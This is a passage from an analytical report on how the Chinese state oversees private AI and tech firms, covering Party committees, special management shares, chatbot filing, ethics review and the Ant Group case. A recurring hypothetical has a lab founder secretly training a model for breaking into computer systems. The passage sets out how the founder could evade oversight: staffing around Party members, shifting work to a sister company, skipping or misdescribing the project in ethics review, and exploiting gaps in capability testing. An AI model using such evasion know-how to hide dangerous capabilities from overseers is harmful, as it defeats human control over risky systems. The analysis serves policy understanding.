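Foreign shareholders may discourage the more intrusive clauses. State-owned companies that also listed in Hong Kong or abroad adopted about one fewer of the ten clauses than other state-owned adopters, though Lin and Milhaupt found no clear effect among private firms. Chen and Lin (2021) argue in *Foreign Political Interference in the Governance of Listed Companies* that, for Chinese businesses listed in Hong Kong, the market's response to Party-building depends on how a company's stakeholders interact. But a Party committee can have influence without being mentioned in the charter, and foreign shareholders can't vote on conversations between the founder and the committee's secretary.

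### Command or display

People who fear these committees believe that the secretary takes instructions from the Party outside and makes sure the company follows them. The Party constitution partly supports this view. It requires workplace organisations to carry out the resolutions of higher Party bodies, and members who disobey face discipline ranging from a warning to expulsion. Lucas cites reports from around 2017 in which senior executives of multinationals said that Party organisations were pressing them harder over operations, investment and access to technology. One European executive said that once the organisation is part of a company's governance, "they have direct rights". The companies resisted some of this pressure and gave in to some.

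The opposite view is that the committee is a show of loyalty run by management. A firm sets one up, pays for its study sessions, perhaps makes a trusted vice-president its secretary, and gains some goodwill with local officials. The charter data fit this view better. If the Party had been using the committees to command private firms, more than 2% of the firms' charters would probably provide for prior consultation between the committee and the board, although the Party might have preferred to leave this unwritten.

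Some evidence suggests that firms with Party organisations do well. Gong and Wang (2020), in *党组织建设与民营企业生命力*, used a 2012 national survey of private firms and found that those with a Party organisation had an operating rate 3.2% higher on average. Their owners were also 4.5% more inclined to plan for rapid growth. Thriving firms may simply be more likely to have a Party organisation, but the result held when Gong and Wang used several statistical methods to correct for this. If the finding is right, it counts against the idea that the organisations were mostly a burden on managers. But the survey predates the 2015 campaign, and a firm can prosper under either arrangement.

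Overlap between the committee and management is ambiguous evidence, although people often cite it as a sign that the Party commands the firm. If a lab's head of operations is also its Party secretary, the founder may have chosen this person to keep the committee harmless, or the Party may have gained an executive bound by its discipline. Both could be true of the same person at different times. In a letter to the American securities regulator, Lin and Milhaupt argued that such double appointments are material information for investors because they indicate how much influence the Party-state has over a company. The appointments do show a connection, but they don't show whether the Party is instructing management or management is directing the committee.

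Neither the charter study nor the 2012 survey looked for a case in which a private firm's Party committee overruled its founder on a business decision, which would be a real test of the committee's power. In the best-known clash between the state and a technology founder, which ended with Jack Ma giving up control of Ant, the visible pressure came from regulators. This suggests that officials don't rely on a private company's Party committee when they want to force the company to do something. Most likely, the committee is mainly for show in an ordinary year and becomes a channel for the Party when someone senior decides to use it. That change is quick because higher Party bodies already approve the secretaries, and members are already subject to Party discipline.

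### Keeping a breakthrough from the branch

Suppose the Hangzhou lab imagined earlier, with its model for breaking into computer systems, has 200 staff, about 14 of them Party members. The founder wants to keep the model from the state for a month. The secretary of the lab's Party branch is also its head of human resources.

If the Party uses the branch to direct the firm, a founder who wanted to act alone would have to hide the plan well before the model was finished. A branch secretary consulted by the board on major decisions would hear about the chips, the budget and the purpose of the training run. The secretary could also legitimately ask what the model was for, as part of overseeing the firm's compliance with the law. To keep the plan secret, the founder would have to mislead the secretary from the start or win the secretary over completely.

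If management runs the Party branch for show, the secretary may not know what the firm is planning, or may know and keep quiet out of loyalty to the founder. That would help a firm trying to act alone, because the secretary wouldn't alert the authorities as long as that loyalty held. But an engineer who obeyed the National Security Law's duty to report could still go to the police without telling the secretary.

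The founder could also keep Party members out of the project. If 7% of engineers were members, as in the general population, a randomly chosen team of ten would have a 48% chance (0.93 to the tenth power) of including none. For a team of 30, the chance falls to 11%. A careful founder could improve on these odds, because colleagues often know who goes to branch meetings. But the best engineers for the job may include members, and excluding every member would look odd to those excluded.

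Neither the Party constitution's articles on workplace organisations nor the company laws require a lab to give its Party branch the results of a training run. The branch relies on what its members happen to know, so it is a weak monitor of a small, disciplined team but a much better one of a large project that needs purchasing staff, data-centre technicians and lawyers.

The branch would be more useful for discovering the plan than for stopping it. It has no power to switch off servers or dismiss the founder, unless the lab is among the few companies whose charters let the Party nominate managers. It can pressure members, but it cannot discipline a founder who has never joined the Party. Even expelling a member normally requires a branch meeting and approval from a higher discipline commission, although a higher body can decide directly in exceptional circumstances. The most effective thing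 the branch could do is call someone with the power to send the police.

A Party secretary in a private firm depends on what colleagues disclose and what the founder will tolerate. A director appointed by a state shareholder is in a stronger position, with a board seat and sometimes a veto.

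## Special management shares, from ByteDance to Alibaba

A state investor gets such a seat by buying a special management share, often called a golden share. The investor, a state-backed fund or company, pays a small sum for about 1% of a firm's Chinese operating company, usually the one that holds its licences. In return it gains some mix of a director, a say over content and a veto over certain decisions.

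### From privatisation to licensing

The idea came from British privatisation in the 1980s, when the government kept golden shares in companies it was selling so that it could block a takeover or the sale of a major asset. Xi Jinping's 2013 reform programme had a similar aim, according to *China’s New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies* (Wei, 2023), a Wall Street Journal report that drew on officials and government advisers. The state would sell its majority stakes in media and other firms to private investors but keep some control through the special share. An official quoted in China Daily's *Key step in SOE reform on the way* (2015) described the same arrangement for state-owned enterprises, in which private owners could take the majority and run the business while the state kept "a veto right over major decisions".

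By 2016, officials were applying the idea to online media companies that the state had never owned. They suggested that state-owned companies take at least 1% of private firms, according to The Standard's *State buys into Douyin Kuaishou*, and Wei's sources said they discussed offering licences to expand in return. The CAC then wrote special management shares into a regulation in May 2017. Article 6, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), makes online news providers that meet certain conditions "subject to a special management share system". The article does not give the conditions, the size of the stake or the rights that come with it, and it leaves the details to later CAC rules. The regulation covered social networks and video apps as well as news sites, because it defines news broadly enough to include comment on politics and the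 economy and requires a licence for apps, microblogs and live streams that carry it.

News apps were among the first companies to sell special management shares. Reuters (2021) reported that Yidian Zixun and Qutoutiao, which collect articles from other outlets, sold stakes to state-linked entities, and that Sina News sold one in an affiliated company. These three and ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, obtained operating licences within two years of agreeing to the shares.

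The most frequent buyer is the China Internet Investment Fund, which usually buys through subsidiaries. The CAC and the finance ministry set it up in 2016, and it aims to manage 100 billion yuan ($15.4 billion), according to Euronews (2021).

### ByteDance

On April 30, 2021, WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology became the registered owner of 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, started the Beijing company in 2012, and it held licences for Toutiao and for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The buyer paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That price would value Beijing ByteDance at about $31 million, far too low for the main Chinese arm of what was then the world's largest private technology company, so the state was evidently paying for something other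 than a share of the profits.

BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021) names the three state bodies behind the buyer: the China Internet Investment Fund, the national broadcaster China Media Group, and the investment arm of Beijing's city government. The deal let them appoint one of the company's three directors, and they chose Wu Shugang, a CAC official. ByteDance negotiated for the state to invest in the Beijing company rather than the holding company that owns its overseas businesses, including TikTok. According to one of Reuters' sources, ByteDance agreed to the arrangement in late 2019, about a year and a half before the stake appeared in the register.

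Accounts of the director's power differ. People close to the subsidiary told Wei that the director could veto content on Douyin and other apps, and vote on personnel, pay, investments and asset sales. The Financial Times reported that Wu had a say over business strategy, according to The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*. But Reuters' source said that Wu had an office in one of ByteDance's Beijing buildings and rarely attended meetings, and that ByteDance usually dealt with the CAC directly. These accounts are compatible, since a regulator that can contact the company directly at any time has little need to vote through a director.

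ByteDance said the subsidiary had to accept the share to obtain licences for its apps and had no input into TikTok or the parent's other global operations. In 2022 the company renamed the unit Beijing Douyin Information Service. It wanted people to stop confusing the unit with the offshore parent, according to The Information.

### Why 1% of the operating company can be enough

If a state fund bought 10% of the Cayman Islands parent of Weibo, the social media company, it would be an ordinary minority shareholder. It would probably have less than a tenth of the votes, because one class of Weibo's shares carries three votes each. The parent doesn't own the licensed business in China and controls it only through contracts.

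Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that the state got much more for 1% of the Chinese company. In April 2020, WangTouTongDa, which belongs to the China Internet Investment Fund, paid 10.7 million yuan for 1% of Beijing Weimeng Technology, the holder of Weibo's main licences. The stake gave WangTouTongDa the right to appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and to veto certain content decisions and certain future financings.

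Four employees of Weibo or its parent company hold the other 99% of Weimeng on paper, under the usual contracts that give Weibo control. WangTouTongDa, the state investor, signed none of these contracts, so Weibo cannot vote its shares or force it to sell them. Weibo maintains that it still controls Weimeng, which is plausible with 99% of the votes. Weimeng and the other firms that Weibo controls by contract brought in about 86% of Weibo's revenue in 2025.

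ByteDance's structure is similar. According to a corporate chart described by Fortune (2023), the state holds its 1% stake in the Beijing Douyin company, which is linked to the ByteDance parent by contracts.

Even so, 1% of the shares and one of three board seats do not give the state control, because the other two directors can outvote its director whenever they agree. The share is "special" because it carries a veto, and the veto's scope depends on an agreement that the public seldom sees. Weibo's disclosure is unusually specific because American securities law requires the company to describe its structure to investors, but it does not list the "certain matters" that the state can veto.

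### Kuaishou, Alibaba and Tencent

State investors bought into three more large groups in 2022 and 2023. Kuaishou, Douyin's main rival in short videos, sold a stake to the Beijing city government's broadcaster (Shen, *Beijing broadcaster’s 1 per cent stake in short video app Kuaishou*). Stakes in two Alibaba units became public in January 2023 (Inquirer, *China acquires ‘golden shares’ in two Alibaba units*, 2023). Tencent was still discussing a stake in one of its main Chinese operating subsidiaries at that time (Financial Times, carried by Moomoo as *China moves to take ‘golden shares’ in Alibaba and Tencent units*). The talks led to a purchase that October (Ye, *Beijing takes ‘golden share’ in a Tencent subsidiary, records show*).

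| Unit (group) | State buyer of 1% | Date | Price | New director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youku Film and Television (Alibaba) | Vehicle of Zhejiang Media Group | September 2022 | Not reported | Jin Jun, a manager at the media group |
| Beijing Kuaishou Technology (Kuaishou) | Beijing Radio and Television Station | October 26, 2022 | 1.01 million yuan | Shi Yesen, from the broadcaster |
| Guangzhou Lujiao (Alibaba) | WangTouSuiCheng, under the China Internet Investment Fund | December 2022 or January 4, 2023 | Not reported | Shares the name of a CAC official |
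| Shenzhen Yayue Technology (Tencent) | Wangtou Zhicheng, under the same fund | October 18, 2023 | 600,000 yuan | None reported |

The later date for Guangzhou Lujiao and the detail about its director come from Bloomberg (2023), which also found that the fund vehicle's backers included the state firms CITIC, China Post and China Mobile. The Financial Times, as relayed by Inquirer, reported that the purpose of the stake was to tighten state control over content on Alibaba's video service Youku and its web browser, although Guangzhou Lujiao's registered business, "research and experimentation", might suggest an AI laboratory.

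The state had already bought into Kuaishou in 2018, when the China Internet Investment Fund acquired about 1% of its Cayman Islands parent, according to Yang and Goh in *China’s Kuaishou says state broadcaster has no veto rights over business*. The broadcaster's purchase four years later suggests that an offshore holding did not give officials everything they wanted, though the two buyers answer to different levels of government and may have had different aims. Kuaishou denied that the broadcaster could veto its business decisions and said the Beijing unit was cooperating with the broadcaster on content. If that is accurate, some of these stakes give the state considerably less power than its stake in Weibo does.

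### The AI labs

As of late 2026, no public source documents a special management share in Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) or MiniMax, an AI developer in Shanghai. This is stronger evidence that Baidu has no such share than that the unlisted labs have none, because Baidu has foreign shareholders and would probably have to disclose the stake, as Weibo does. An unlisted lab could have an agreement without outsiders knowing. Reuters' sources said a stake can take a year or longer to appear in the register.

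ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest AI developers, have special management shares somewhere in their groups. However, reports on these stakes connect them with video, news, browsers and internet services, and no report identifies the subsidiary involved as the owner of the group's AI models. A director at Youku has no formal say over the Qwen team if Qwen belongs to another Alibaba company.

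Ordinary state investment is far more common than special management shares. State-linked investors supplied more than 90% of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, up from 79% a year earlier (China Money Network, *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape*, 2026). In *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, Chen (2026) describes a technology sector that thrives on this money while investors argue over how much risk public funds should take. Thomas Gatley of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, cited by Wei, estimates that companies between 20% and 80% state-owned make up about 26% of the total market value of companies listed in mainland China.

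These figures measure where capital comes from, but influence is harder to measure. The best evidence is Lin and Milhaupt's study of corporate charters, which found that private firms with larger state shareholdings were more likely to give the Party a role in choosing managers. The shareholdings may not have caused this, since firms close to the state might seek both state investment and a Party role. The study also concerns holdings whose influence seems to grow with their size, whereas a special management share carries its rights at just 1%. The China Internet Investment Fund has invested in two AI companies, SenseTime and CloudWalk, but BusinessLIVE treated its SenseTime investment as routine and the appointment of a director at ByteDance as highly unusual. State investment in DeepSeek would likewise not bring a veto unless the investors had negotiated one.

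### Content, strategy or protection

The documents support the view that the shares exist to control content. The 2017 regulation is about news, Weibo's veto covers content decisions, and state media companies bought the shares in Kuaishou and Youku. If that were their only purpose, the state would have little reason to take a share in a lab that sold software to factories, and more reason to take one in a lab with a public chatbot, because a chatbot answers questions about politics.

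But control of content cannot explain the state's stake in Full Truck Alliance, an app that matches lorries with cargo. The China Internet Investment Fund bought into it around 2019 or 2020, and one of Reuters' sources said the holding was effectively a special management share. Didi was in talks about a similar stake in late 2021. According to the same report, officials had come to see large private stores of data as a national asset and wanted some control over them. Wei's sources said the government also wanted a say in what happened to TikTok's recommendation algorithm after the Trump administration tried to force a sale of TikTok's American business, and did not want the algorithm to go to a foreign buyer. By 2023 the CAC's director at the ByteDance subsidiary came from the agency's bureau for data security and algorithm governance. A leading AI model has more in common with that algorithm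 than with a news site, so this motive would apply even more strongly to an AI lab.

Sayari (2026), a corporate data company, says the share can give its holder control over content and major investment decisions, up to a veto. This fairly describes what a share can include, but Kuaishou's denial is a reason not to assume that every share carries all of these powers.

Companies may also accept the shares for protection. Reuters' source said officials had implied that a stake would help a firm get its licences, which fits ByteDance's explanation. But the shares offer little protection. Full Truck Alliance already had the state fund as a shareholder when the CAC began investigating the company in July 2021. Feng Chucheng, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum in Beijing, told BusinessLIVE that a state-backed investor was not enough to solve ByteDance's regulatory problems with a stock market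 listing. Firms also do not seem free to decline, since Wei found that selling a stake to a government body that asks for one is crucial to staying in business.

The most likely history combines these motives. Officials first used the shares to police online media, and firms agreed because they needed licences. From about 2019, the CAC saw a use for the shares at companies with valuable data or technology. That last step is the one that matters for an AI lab, but the evidence for it comes mostly from anonymous sources.

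### What the share could do about an unreleased model

Suppose the Hangzhou lab has sold 1% of its operating company to a CAC fund, on terms that combine the ones Weibo disclosed with the ones people described at ByteDance. The lab has nearly finished training its model for breaking into computer systems.

The veto over financing would have been the state's best chance to interfere. A lab that needed new investors to pay for chips would have needed approval from the state's director, who could have demanded to know what the chips were for and refused if the answer was unsatisfactory. A rich founder could have avoided this by paying for the training run without outside money. The director could also have voted against selling the model to a foreign company, but the other two directors could have outvoted the state's unless the agreement gave the state a veto over the sale.

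Once the lab had trained the model, the share would be much less useful to the state. A veto over content could keep a chatbot from the public, but it would not stop a model from secretly breaking into foreign data centres, because that involves no published content. The founder could also run the model on the lab's own servers without telling the director, since this would not normally need a board resolution. The known terms give the state no right to a copy of the weights, and no power to dismiss the founder or choose what the researchers work on. To do any of these things, officials would have to use the security statutes or send the police.

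A founder who expected trouble could also train the model in a sister company where the state had no stake. The state could ask for 1% of that company too, but ByteDance's stake took about a year and a half to go from agreement to registration. Even if the director could start work sooner, buying a share is a slow way to respond to a sudden breakthrough. The state would need to hold the share already, and at most of the leading labs there is no sign that it does.

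The CAC does not need a stake in a lab to regulate its public-facing products, because its filing requirement applies equally to labs with no state ownership.

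## The registration of algorithms and AI models

A company may not launch a public chatbot until the CAC has accepted its filing, and officials can decline to accept it. The Chinese word for the filing, *bei'an*, suggests only putting something on record. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, about two weeks after the filing rules for such services took effect.

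### From news feeds to chatbots

China has no comprehensive AI law, according to DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026). Regulators have instead written separate rules for each type of product as it became important, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls "small-incision" legislation.

The CAC first built its register for recommendation algorithms. Its provisions, in force since March 1, 2022, cover software that selects or ranks what people see, such as the software behind Douyin's video feed. If a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", the provider must file the algorithm within ten working days of launch and attach a self-assessment. That phrase is vague enough to cover almost any popular app where people read or post opinions. Rules on "deep synthesis" (synthetic text, images, voices and video) took effect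 on January 10, 2023. They extended filing to companies that offer such tools or supply the technology behind them, and required labels on synthetic content that might mislead people.

The main rules for chatbots are the interim measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other regulators issued on July 10, 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Since August 15 of that year, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm.

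Most of the rules regulators have added since cover particular products. From September 2025, providers had to put visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the CAC sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations. Both apps belong to ByteDance, so the state's special management share in that group did not prevent the sanctions. In April 2026, the CAC and four other departments announced rules for companion chatbots that imitate a human personality. The rules came into force in July and, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), cover such a service from deployment to termination.

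### One chatbot through filing

Suppose the Hangzhou lab needs income and decides to offer a chatbot to the public. Because it trained the underlying model itself, it needs a full filing. If it had built an app on another company's filed model, it would only have had to register the app with the local cyberspace office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the full procedure a "dual filing", in which the company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial one.

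The lab has to test its model before it applies. The first detailed guide to the tests was TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 and CSET, a Georgetown centre, has translated into English. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since November 1, 2025, and is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but its introduction lists support for filing among its purposes, so an applicant would be unwise to ignore it.

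The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include infringing copyright, invading privacy and giving inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The lab must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31, with 50 or more for each political or discriminatory risk, and update them every month. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a chatbot can't pass by declining to discuss politics.

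Assessors then draw samples and apply these pass marks:

| What they check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each medium (text, images and so on) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data for each medium | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main test questions | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
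| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A model could give objectionable answers to 100 of 1,000 test questions and still pass, but it would fail if it refused to answer 16 of 300 harmless questions.

The lab sends the provincial office an application form and its self-assessment report. It normally attaches the user agreement, the rules its data annotators follow, its list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials can also question the chatbot themselves. If the provincial office is satisfied, it sends the application to the central CAC, which publishes a list of the services that complete filing. The interim measures set no deadline for this process. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), companies in Beijing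 had filed 216 large models by February 2026, and officials there had cut the average time to two months by giving applicants one-to-one guidance. After launch, the lab must display the model's name and filing number in the app.

A lab that skipped these steps would have more to fear from a suspension of its service than from a fine. Under Article 21 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, available in English from AGORA, regulators are to apply the penalties in the cybersecurity, data and personal information laws. If those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend the service if the company refuses. The 2022 provisions add a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), which would matter little to a large lab.

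Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reports that enforcement intensified markedly at the end of 2025. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products, according to a July digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, though that total covers all kinds of violations, not only missing filings.

By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 apps that run on filed models (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). The register grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025) and 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). It includes DeepSeek and Ernie Bot (Xinhua, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration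 of China*, 2025).

### What officials learn from a filing

Officials learn who runs the service, what it is for, where the training data came from, how the company labelled and filtered it, and which words the chatbot blocks. Assessors who follow the national standard also read the lab's technical plans, training records and security audits. Under Article 19 of the interim measures, regulators can later inspect the service. The company must then explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithm works, and give the regulators technical and data support.

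The filing does not require the lab to hand over the model's weights. Assessors read documents and question the model, which the lab runs on its own machines. The lab also does not have to report internal experiments.

The tests also focus on what a model says and hardly cover what it can do. None of the 31 risks concerns a model's ability to break into a computer network or carry out a long task without supervision. The Hangzhou lab's chatbot could pass every test without officials noticing that it was extraordinarily good at finding software flaws. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) traces the standards to the leadership's worry about content that the Party finds objectionable, and doubts how far companies will follow them in the rush to release new models. Chinese authorities have since started work on a separate safety benchmark for large models,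 but the concerns behind it are data leaks and hallucinations (confident false statements), according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026).

Upgrades are another weak point, because the national standard requires an in-house safety assessment after an important upgrade, and officials may review it later. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded 133 new filings and just one change to an existing filing, although Chinese labs update their models frequently. The agency did not explain what counts as a change, but few upgrades seem to go back through the full process. The lab could probably put a much stronger model behind its filed chatbot and do the testing itself. The 133 new filings also come to more than two a day, which leaves central reviewers little time to consider any one lab's intentions.

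### How the 2023 draft softened

The CAC's first draft of the interim measures, published on April 11, 2023, was considerably stricter than the version that took effect that August:

- The draft required generated content to be true and accurate. The final text requires effective measures to improve accuracy.
- If a model produced forbidden content, the draft gave the provider three months to retrain it so that it would not do so again. The final text keeps the duty to correct the model but drops the deadline.
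- The draft made providers verify users' real identities and threatened violators with fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Both provisions disappeared.
- Every generative AI product for the public needed a security assessment under the draft. The final text requires one only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.
- The final text exempts research and internal use. The draft had no such clause.

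Han Kun Law Offices (2023) attributed the changes to public feedback and found the final measures more tolerant of immature services. This is reasonable evidence that AI companies can bargain with their regulators, since the companies had the most to gain from every change. But powerful state bodies may have helped them. The CAC issued the draft alone, then issued the final measures jointly with bodies responsible for economic growth and technology, including the NDRC and the ministries of science and industry. Those bodies wanted much the same changes as the companies, so it is hard to tell from the two texts whose objections mattered. The CAC also made no concessions on political content, and both versions ban material that incites subversion or separatism.

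DeepSeek, Baidu, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud company also helped draft the national standard, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies therefore helped set the tests that their own chatbots must pass. This influence is useful while officials are still deciding what a rule should require, but it doesn't help a founder much after that, and it doesn't give a firm the power to refuse an order.

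### What censorship costs a lab

If the content rules made Chinese models much worse, few Chinese labs would get near a decisive strategic advantage, and the question of whether a private firm could act alone would hardly arise. In 2023, many observers expected the rules to have roughly this effect on the models. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Baidu launched Ernie Bot with pre-recorded demonstrations, and that commentators predicted censorship would stop it from competing with Western products. Tests by researchers and journalists in the following months seemed to confirm that prediction.

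Three years later, the prediction looks wrong, at least about adoption. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have built models that compete internationally, as ChinaFile's title suggests. The most likely explanation is that the rules mainly concern politics, while most customers want help with code, documents or mathematics. The 5% limit on unnecessary refusals also discourages labs from making their chatbots too restrictive.

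Complying with the rules costs money, because a lab has to filter its training data, update its keyword list every week and employ people to monitor the service. This expense is a heavier burden for a small company than for Alibaba. But the same rules also shelter Chinese firms in their home market. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* calls "local-first" the de facto principle for AI services aimed at the Chinese public.

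Worldwide adoption is only indirect evidence about capability, because people may choose a slightly weaker model that is cheap and free to download. To measure properly how much the rules weaken a model, someone would have to train the same model with and without them. Any such loss would affect only models meant for the public, because a lab that never intended to release its model could leave out the filters.

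### The model that nobody has released

The interim measures apply to services offered "to the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China", in the translation quoted by Backer (2023). Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The filing rules therefore clearly do not cover a model that only a lab's own engineers can use, however powerful it is. They also do not cover a model offered only to customers abroad, though technology exports have their own registration system. Backer finds the meaning of "public" unclear in borderline cases, and a model sold to a few hundred Chinese businesses might or might not be covered.

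The exemption made sense in 2023 because regulators wanted to control what people could read without slowing research, and the public doesn't see the output of an unreleased model.

A newer rule does cover AI research. On April 3, 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures on its ethics review, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates in full. The agencies had published a draft for comment in August 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence a Brave New World* (2025). The measures apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to public order, life or health, among other things, with no exception for models that stay in-house.

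Under these measures, a company engaged in AI research must set up an ethics committee. The head of any project with such risks must apply to the committee, describing the project's aims, funding, algorithms, data sources and expected products, and must include an emergency plan. The committee normally decides within 30 days. It must consider whether people can control the system and intervene in its operation, and it can reject the project or stop it later. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the draft, describes the committees as a guard against danger to the Party-led social order as well as to human life.

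Some projects then go to a panel of experts convened by the local authorities. The list includes "highly autonomous automated decision-making systems" for situations that involve safety risks. The Hangzhou lab's model for breaking into computer systems would arguably belong on it, particularly as the Chinese word for "safety" also means "security". The lab would have to register the project on a national platform, report on it every year and have its committee review it again about every six months. If the lab complied, officials would learn of the unreleased model from the lab itself.

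Complying would also make it harder for the founder to keep the project secret. At least five committee members must attend an ordinary review, including people with different expertise, such as law and ethics. The general research ethics rules of 2023, which the new measures build on, require some members from outside the organisation. The founder would therefore have to explain the project to several people who had not helped build the model, or mislead them.

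But the procedure starts only if the project's leader applies, and the lab's own committee judges the risks first. A founder planning to attack foreign data centres could either not apply or describe the model, with partial truth, as a tool for finding and repairing software flaws. Article 26 also allows officials to waive the expert panel where filing rules already include ethical requirements. The lab might argue that its chatbot's filing covers the stronger model, though this would be a weak argument for a system it had never filed. The measures do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or give officials a copy of it, and their penalties come from other laws. 闫 (2026) reported in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* that in August 2026 the ministry was still organising cities to try out the reviews.

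The ethics measures narrow the gap on paper, but they rely on the honesty of the people a worried state would want to check. Regulators appear to want more. Mills reports that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, extends to AI agents and open-source models, although earlier versions were guidance without penalties. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) describes plans for standards that would apply from development onwards, partly out of concern that AI could escape human control, but gives no timetable. The NDRC has said it will speed up work on a general AI law. No rule in force requires labs to report every training run above a certain size. Such a rule would close most of the gap, because officials could compare a lab's reports with its electricity use and its chips. The CAC can open an inquiry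 into an individual lab, as it has with DeepSeek and Moonshot, but it first needs a reason to do so.

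## Ant Group and Didi after they crossed the regulators

Officials found a reason to act against Ant Group and Didi when each company tried to sell shares to the public. They halted Ant's listing two days before trading was due to begin in November 2020 and opened an inquiry into Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York in June 2021. Both cases were part of a 2020 to 2022 crackdown on technology companies that cost them more than $1 trillion in market value, according to The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview with the legal scholar Angela Zhang.

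### A speech and a cancelled listing

Ant's payment app, Alipay, had about a billion users, whom Ant steered towards loans and investment funds. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, controlled Ant. On October 24, 2020, the day after Ant set the price of its shares, Ma addressed a financial conference in Shanghai. In the translation on the blog Interconnected, he compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, to a "seniors club" and accused banks of a "pawnshop mentality" for relying on collateral. He also said regulators could not manage an airport the way they managed a railway station. Ma twice cited Xi Jinping in support, and said he had been torn about whether to speak.

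Within two days, the financial press published criticism, including Caixin's *Jack Ma Needs a Refresher on How Financial Regulation Works* (2020). On November 2, the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives. The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing the next day, and Ant then called off the Hong Kong half of the offering. According to China Daily, Ant had been about to raise $34.4 billion, more than Saudi Aramco's record of $29.4 billion.

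The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing under Article 26 of the registration measures for its technology board and Article 60 of its own listing rules. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) states that "material matters" had arisen, so Ant might no longer qualify to list. Those matters were the summons and a change in the regulation of financial technology. Regulators had therefore created both grounds for the halt, one of them only the day before.

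The securities regulator defended the halt as a legal decision by the exchange, according to *Postponed Ant Group IPO a legal decision by Shanghai bourse* (Shi, 2020). Fortune (2021) states that Xi personally scuttled the offering. On November 5, Ant and its underwriters announced that they had themselves decided to suspend the offering and would refund investors. *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2021) calls this the company's own decision, which the exchange "respects and supports".

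### How Ma lost control of Ant

The market regulator then raided Alibaba on December 24, 2020, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and the four financial regulators summoned Ant again two days later. In *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*, the People's Bank of China accused Ant of poor governance, defying compliance requirements, shutting out rivals and harming consumers. It cited the Party leadership's instructions to prevent "disorderly capital expansion" and told Ant to produce a plan and a timetable as soon as possible.

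The plan was ready by April 2021, and Pekingnology's *On Ant Group and 34 tech companies* (2021) translates the central bank's account of it. The whole group had to apply to become a financial holding company, which would bring all its financial businesses under supervision. Ant had to separate Alipay from its lending products, Huabei and Jiebei, because regulators objected to it offering loans during payments. It also had to get a licence for its credit-reporting business and shrink its huge money-market fund, Yu'ebao. The newsletter cites a Financial Times report from six weeks earlier that Ant was defying official pressure to share more of its customer data.

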